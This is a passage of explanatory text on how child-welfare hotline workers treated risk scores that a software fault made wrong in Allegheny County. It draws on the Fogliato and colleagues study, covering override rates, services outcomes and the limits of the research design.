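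An analyst can test for this bias by showing reviewers the same file in two versions. One attributes detention to the judge and release to the algorithm, and the other swaps them. If reviewers prefer "the judge's" decision 70% of the time in both versions, they are following the label. Asking reviewers for their own decision before they learn what anyone else decided would also help, at no extra cost.

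### When the tool displayed the wrong score

A software fault at the Allegheny hotline let researchers evaluate workers' overrides without outcomes or expert opinions. After the county introduced its tool in August 2016, some database queries wrongly returned zeros, so the tool calculated scores from false information. The county later discovered the fault, and researchers could compare the score each worker saw with a corrected one. Fogliato and colleagues used 10,946 reports from August 2016 to December 2017 to test whether workers made *corrective overrides*, meaning that they departed from the tool more often when its score was wrong.

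| Score on the worker's screen | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Lower than the corrected score | 5,836 | 53% |
| Same as the corrected score | 2,458 | 22% |
| Higher than the corrected score | 2,652 | 24% |

Most of the errors were small, and only about 10% of cases were off by more than 5 points on the 20-point scale. But small errors often removed the flag that requires a supervisor's approval to screen out a report. Of the 2,849 reports that should have had a flag, 1,958 (69%) did not show one, and 41 other reports showed a flag by mistake.

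When a report should have had a flag, workers screened it out about equally often whether or not the flag appeared. Most of these screen-outs (the 23% counted earlier) therefore didn't override anything the worker saw.

#### How workers treated wrong scores

The researchers used a regression to compare reports with the same corrected score, allowing for the month, the worker and the type of allegation. Workers investigated more often when the displayed score was too low, whereas they would have investigated less often if they had simply followed the screen. The coefficient was 0.53 (95% confidence interval 0.42 to 0.64), which would raise the chance of investigation from 57%, the average at the time, to about 69%.

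These extra investigations seem justified. Among the families that workers investigated, those whose displayed score was too low were more likely to receive services or have an old case reopened. The coefficient of about 1.0 corresponds to raising a one-in-three chance to about 58%.

When the displayed score was too high, workers also investigated slightly more often, by enough to raise a 57% chance of investigation to about 61%. These families were no less likely to receive services, so there is little sign that the investigations were needless. Workers also investigated the 41 reports with a mistaken flag more often than similar reports without a flag, but those families were less likely to need services. This could mean that a mandatory flag pushes workers into needless investigations, but 41 reports are too few to establish it.

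Fogliato and colleagues also describe a 2012 study by Bushway, Owens and Piehl of arithmetic errors in Maryland's sentencing recommendations. Judges tended to discount recommendations that were mistakenly too high, but they became more lenient when a recommendation for a violent offence was mistakenly too low. The Allegheny workers were better at catching scores that were too low, so people's ability to catch errors in one direction may not carry over from one setting to another.

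#### Did workers notice the errors?

The researchers acknowledge that the fault did not affect reports at random. They could partly predict from a case's features which scores would be wrong. Replacing a count with zero causes the largest error when the true count is high, so the fault probably lowered the scores of families with long histories. Workers could see those histories in the county's records, and may have investigated because the family looked worrying, without noticing anything odd about the score.

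Before the tool was introduced, workers were already investigating 65% of the reports it would have flagged, which supports this doubt. Counting every investigation of a report with a missing flag as a caught error would therefore greatly overstate how many errors workers caught. Nobody has been able to reproduce the fault, so the researchers couldn't identify which earlier reports it would have affected and compare them with the reports it did affect.

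We can be fairly confident that workers did not follow the tool blindly, but we can't tell how often they recognised a wrong score. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that access to the original records helped, and that it also helped that many workers had learned to screen reports before the tool existed. Newer staff might do less well.

#### What the corrected score can't measure

The comparison treats the corrected score as the right answer, but it is only the tool's prediction with the right inputs. If the screen shows 8 and the corrected score is 19, a worker who investigates has caught the error, even if the family turns out to be safe. If the screen correctly shows 19 and the worker screens the report out because she has learned that the child's bruises have a medical cause, she may be right, but by this measure she has overridden a correct score. The design can therefore identify when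 workers catch score errors, but not whether children were better off.

The corrected score also uses some information that became available only after the call. The researchers explain that part of the mismatch arose because people's roles changed as a case developed, for example when the county identified a different adult as the suspected abuser. In those cases, there was no error for the worker to notice when she took the call.

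Even the evidence on services covers only the reports that workers screened in. Workers screened out roughly 450 of the reports with a missing flag, and these data don't show how many of those families needed help.

The study also compares workers' decisions with those the tool would have made alone. This comparison requires no outcomes if it covers only who would be investigated. Workers using the tool screened in 62% of reports involving Black children and 53% of other reports. Investigating the reports with the highest scores at the same overall rate would have produced 66% and 51%, a gap of 15 points instead of 9. But this calculation uses the scores that workers saw, including the wrong ones, so it describes the faulty tool. It also can't show whether the workers' decisions or the tool's were more accurate.

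An agency can't ethically show false scores to workers deciding about real families, but it can store every score it displays and recalculate the score whenever someone corrects the underlying data. Some errors have causes unrelated to the family, such as a server failure that affects every report on one afternoon. Reports from that afternoon would be a fairer test than the Allegheny fault, because the families with wrong scores would be no riskier than those reported the day before.
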